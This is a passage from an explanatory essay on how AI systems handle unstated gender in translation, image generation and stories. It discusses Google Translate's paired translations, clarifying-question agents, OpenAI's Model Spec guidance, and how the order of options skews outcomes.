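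The benchmark also makes the ambiguity easier to notice by listing "unknown" among the options. The models that Kotek and colleagues tested had no such list and rarely pointed out the ambiguity themselves. A request for a story differs even more from the benchmark, since "unknown" isn't a usable reply.

### Two translations instead of one

Turkish uses the same pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she", so an English translation often has to specify a gender. Google Translate used to translate "O bir doktor" as "He is a doctor" but used "she" in the equivalent sentence about a nurse. Since 2018, it has offered paired feminine and masculine translations.

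*Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018) described a system with three steps. First, a classifier determined whether the Turkish text left the person's sex open. If it did, the translation model produced a masculine and a feminine version, using a marker at the start of the text to specify which one. Finally, the system checked whether the two versions differed only in gender. If they differed in any other way, even if one said "really" and the other "actually", the system discarded the pair and showed the user a single default translation.

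About 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous, and the system showed both versions for around 60% of those. So out of every 100 queries, it showed both versions for roughly six, and for about four it showed only a default that gave no sign of a choice.

*A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes a simpler method that replaced this one. The system translates the text once, looks for a gendered word where the original doesn't specify gender, and rewrites the sentence with the other gender. Because the second version is an edit of the first, fewer pairs fail the check.

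Google measured how often the system chose a gender that the source left open. Compared with the original system, the new method cut these choices by 95% for Turkish, where the 2018 method had cut them by 60%, and by at least 90% for Hungarian, Finnish and Persian. When it showed a pair of translations, it was right to do so 97% of the time. Counting these choices requires no labour statistics, because a system that shows both versions hasn't favoured either one.

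Chatbots were much worse at the same task. In *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024), ChatGPT had to translate 50 English sentences into Italian, giving every possible gender version of each. It got 16 sentences entirely right. For half of the 50, it left out valid versions, all of them feminine. It also introduced errors, such as changing a psychiatrist to a gynaecologist. That model is now old, but the result shows that a list of "all versions" can itself be skewed.

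Offering a masculine and a feminine version works well for short texts about one person, but a sentence about three people of unstated sex has eight versions (2³). *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (Garg, Gheini et al., 2024) presents a way for ordinary translation models to produce all the grammatically correct alternatives, so that users can pick one in the interface. No similar method exists for stories, where a character's sex might affect other parts of the plot and few users would want to read two 1,000-word versions to choose one.

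### Questions before an image

*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes prototypes built at Google DeepMind that ask the user about a picture before drawing it. The prototypes list what might appear, with a probability and an importance score for each detail. For a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, they might give a fork a 35% probability. They then ask about details that are both uncertain and important, such as the cuisine rather than the type of wood, and suggest answers. Users can also edit the list.

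Over 90% of participants in a study expected such questions to be helpful. People preferred the resulting images to those from an ordinary generator in more than 80% of 550 comparisons. A list of this kind could show "nurse: woman 87%, man 13%", so the user would see the real percentages and be able to change them. But the system's probabilities are its guesses about the request, and Hahn and colleagues say they don't correspond to what the image model would draw from the original prompt.

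A question takes time to answer, so a good system should ask only when the answer is worth it. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as

V(a | h) = E[max_y E(U(y) | h, a, o)] − max_y E(U(y) | h)

where a is the question, h the conversation so far, o the user's answer, y the result and U its usefulness to the user. The outer average runs over the possible answers. The formula compares the best result the system can expect after hearing the answer with the best it can expect now.

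One study trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask valuable questions. The training started with detailed image descriptions and removed some of the details. Another model played a user who knew the full description but revealed only what Qwen3-8B asked about. Qwen3-8B's reward was the share of missing details it recovered. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained model helped users match a reference image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time.

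The participants had a specific picture to reproduce, so the system could learn something by asking. But many people who ask for a picture of a nurse have no particular nurse in mind. Suppose 20% want a woman, 10% want a man and 70% don't mind, and a picture is worth 1 if it suits the user and 0 if it doesn't. Without asking, the system does best by drawing a woman, which suits 90% of users. Asking raises this to 100%, which adds 0.1 to the average value, so the system should skip the question if the interruption takes away more than that.

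In that case, the best policy for each user is to draw a woman every time, which exaggerates the real majority. If the system does ask, the 70% who don't mind will leave the decision to it. The formula doesn't provide a way to choose for them, because both options are equally useful to those users.

### OpenAI's rules for its assistants

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, similarly tells models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. Usually they should attempt the task and mention what information would improve the answer. For example, a model asked about popular colleges in Rochester should assume the user means the city in New York, say so, and offer to cover a different Rochester. Replying only with a question about which city the user means counts as a violation. However, a model asked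 for a Valentine's card to a husband should ask for details, because a generic card would be of little use.

For example, when a user asks what questions to put to "my nurse" before a procedure, the answer should refer to "your nurse" and not to "her". The neutral wording is just as useful and avoids getting a real person's sex wrong. This example doesn't settle how to write about an invented nurse, who may need a name and a pronoun.

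The general rule suggests that a model should write the story, perhaps with a note on what it assumed, because a user who wanted a male nurse can ask for one in the next message. But this reasoning considers each conversation separately. If no user objects to a female nurse, the assumption appears harmless every time, even if none of the nurses across all the outputs are men.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the document on 18 August 2026. The main changes it lists don't include the rules on clarifying questions or stated assumptions.

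Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that models follow it. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) found overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Their test has 596 prompts for 225 rules, an average of fewer than three per rule, so the overall figures are weak evidence of how models handle a nurse's sex.

### Automated requests and pictures

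Software often sends requests without a person waiting for the reply. A program that generates 10,000 customer profiles can't answer a question about each one, and an unexpected note about assumptions could break the next step. OpenAI therefore tells models in such settings to proceed without asking clarifying questions, even if the request is ambiguous. The developer can still specify the proportions in advance or add "unspecified" as a permitted value for sex. If the program summarises existing documents, the model can use neutral wording, which avoids adding facts and doesn't require a reply.

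A model that asked about everything a request leaves open would also ask too many questions. A request for a developer's profile leaves open the developer's age, ethnicity, city and family as well as sex. Asking only about sex would imply that it matters most, but many users wouldn't tolerate questions about all of them. It would help if the model remembered a user's earlier answers, and that option got the most votes on average when Sharma and colleagues let people choose how an image generator should handle stereotypes.

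It is harder to leave a person's sex open in a picture than in words. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022) proposes that image systems given a vague description consider either keeping the vagueness in the picture or producing a varied set of pictures. To keep the vagueness, a generator could show only a developer's hands on a keyboard, or a firefighter behind a mask. This approach fails when the user needs a face, and viewers may still guess the developer's sex from the hands.

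Any set of pictures shows some proportion of men to women. If the system shows one man and one woman, the set is 50% women, which is 30 percentage points above women's share of US developers. A set of four can include no women (0%) or one (25%), but it can't match the actual share of 20%. Labelling the pictures as options rather than as a sample might prevent some misunderstanding, but the system still has to decide how many men and women to show.

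### Which version comes first

When Google shows a feminine and a masculine translation, it orders them alphabetically by gender label, so "feminine" comes first in English. This rule is easy to check and doesn't depend on the job, so the order is the same for nurses and doctors. Saving a translation saves both versions, but someone who pastes a sentence into a letter has to pick one.

The order of the options could have a large effect if many people take whichever comes first. Suppose a chatbot offers two profiles of a developer, one of a man and one of a woman, and 60% of its users take the first profile while the other 40% deliberately choose the man. Then 60% of the profiles people use will describe women if the woman always comes first, and none will if the man always does. A random order gives 30%. To match the workforce figure of 20%, the chatbot would have to put the woman first a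 third of the time.

Stating an assumption has the same problem, since most users will probably keep it. A company therefore still faces the dispute over whether the target should be 20% women, 50% or some other share, though users who care can now see the choice and change it.
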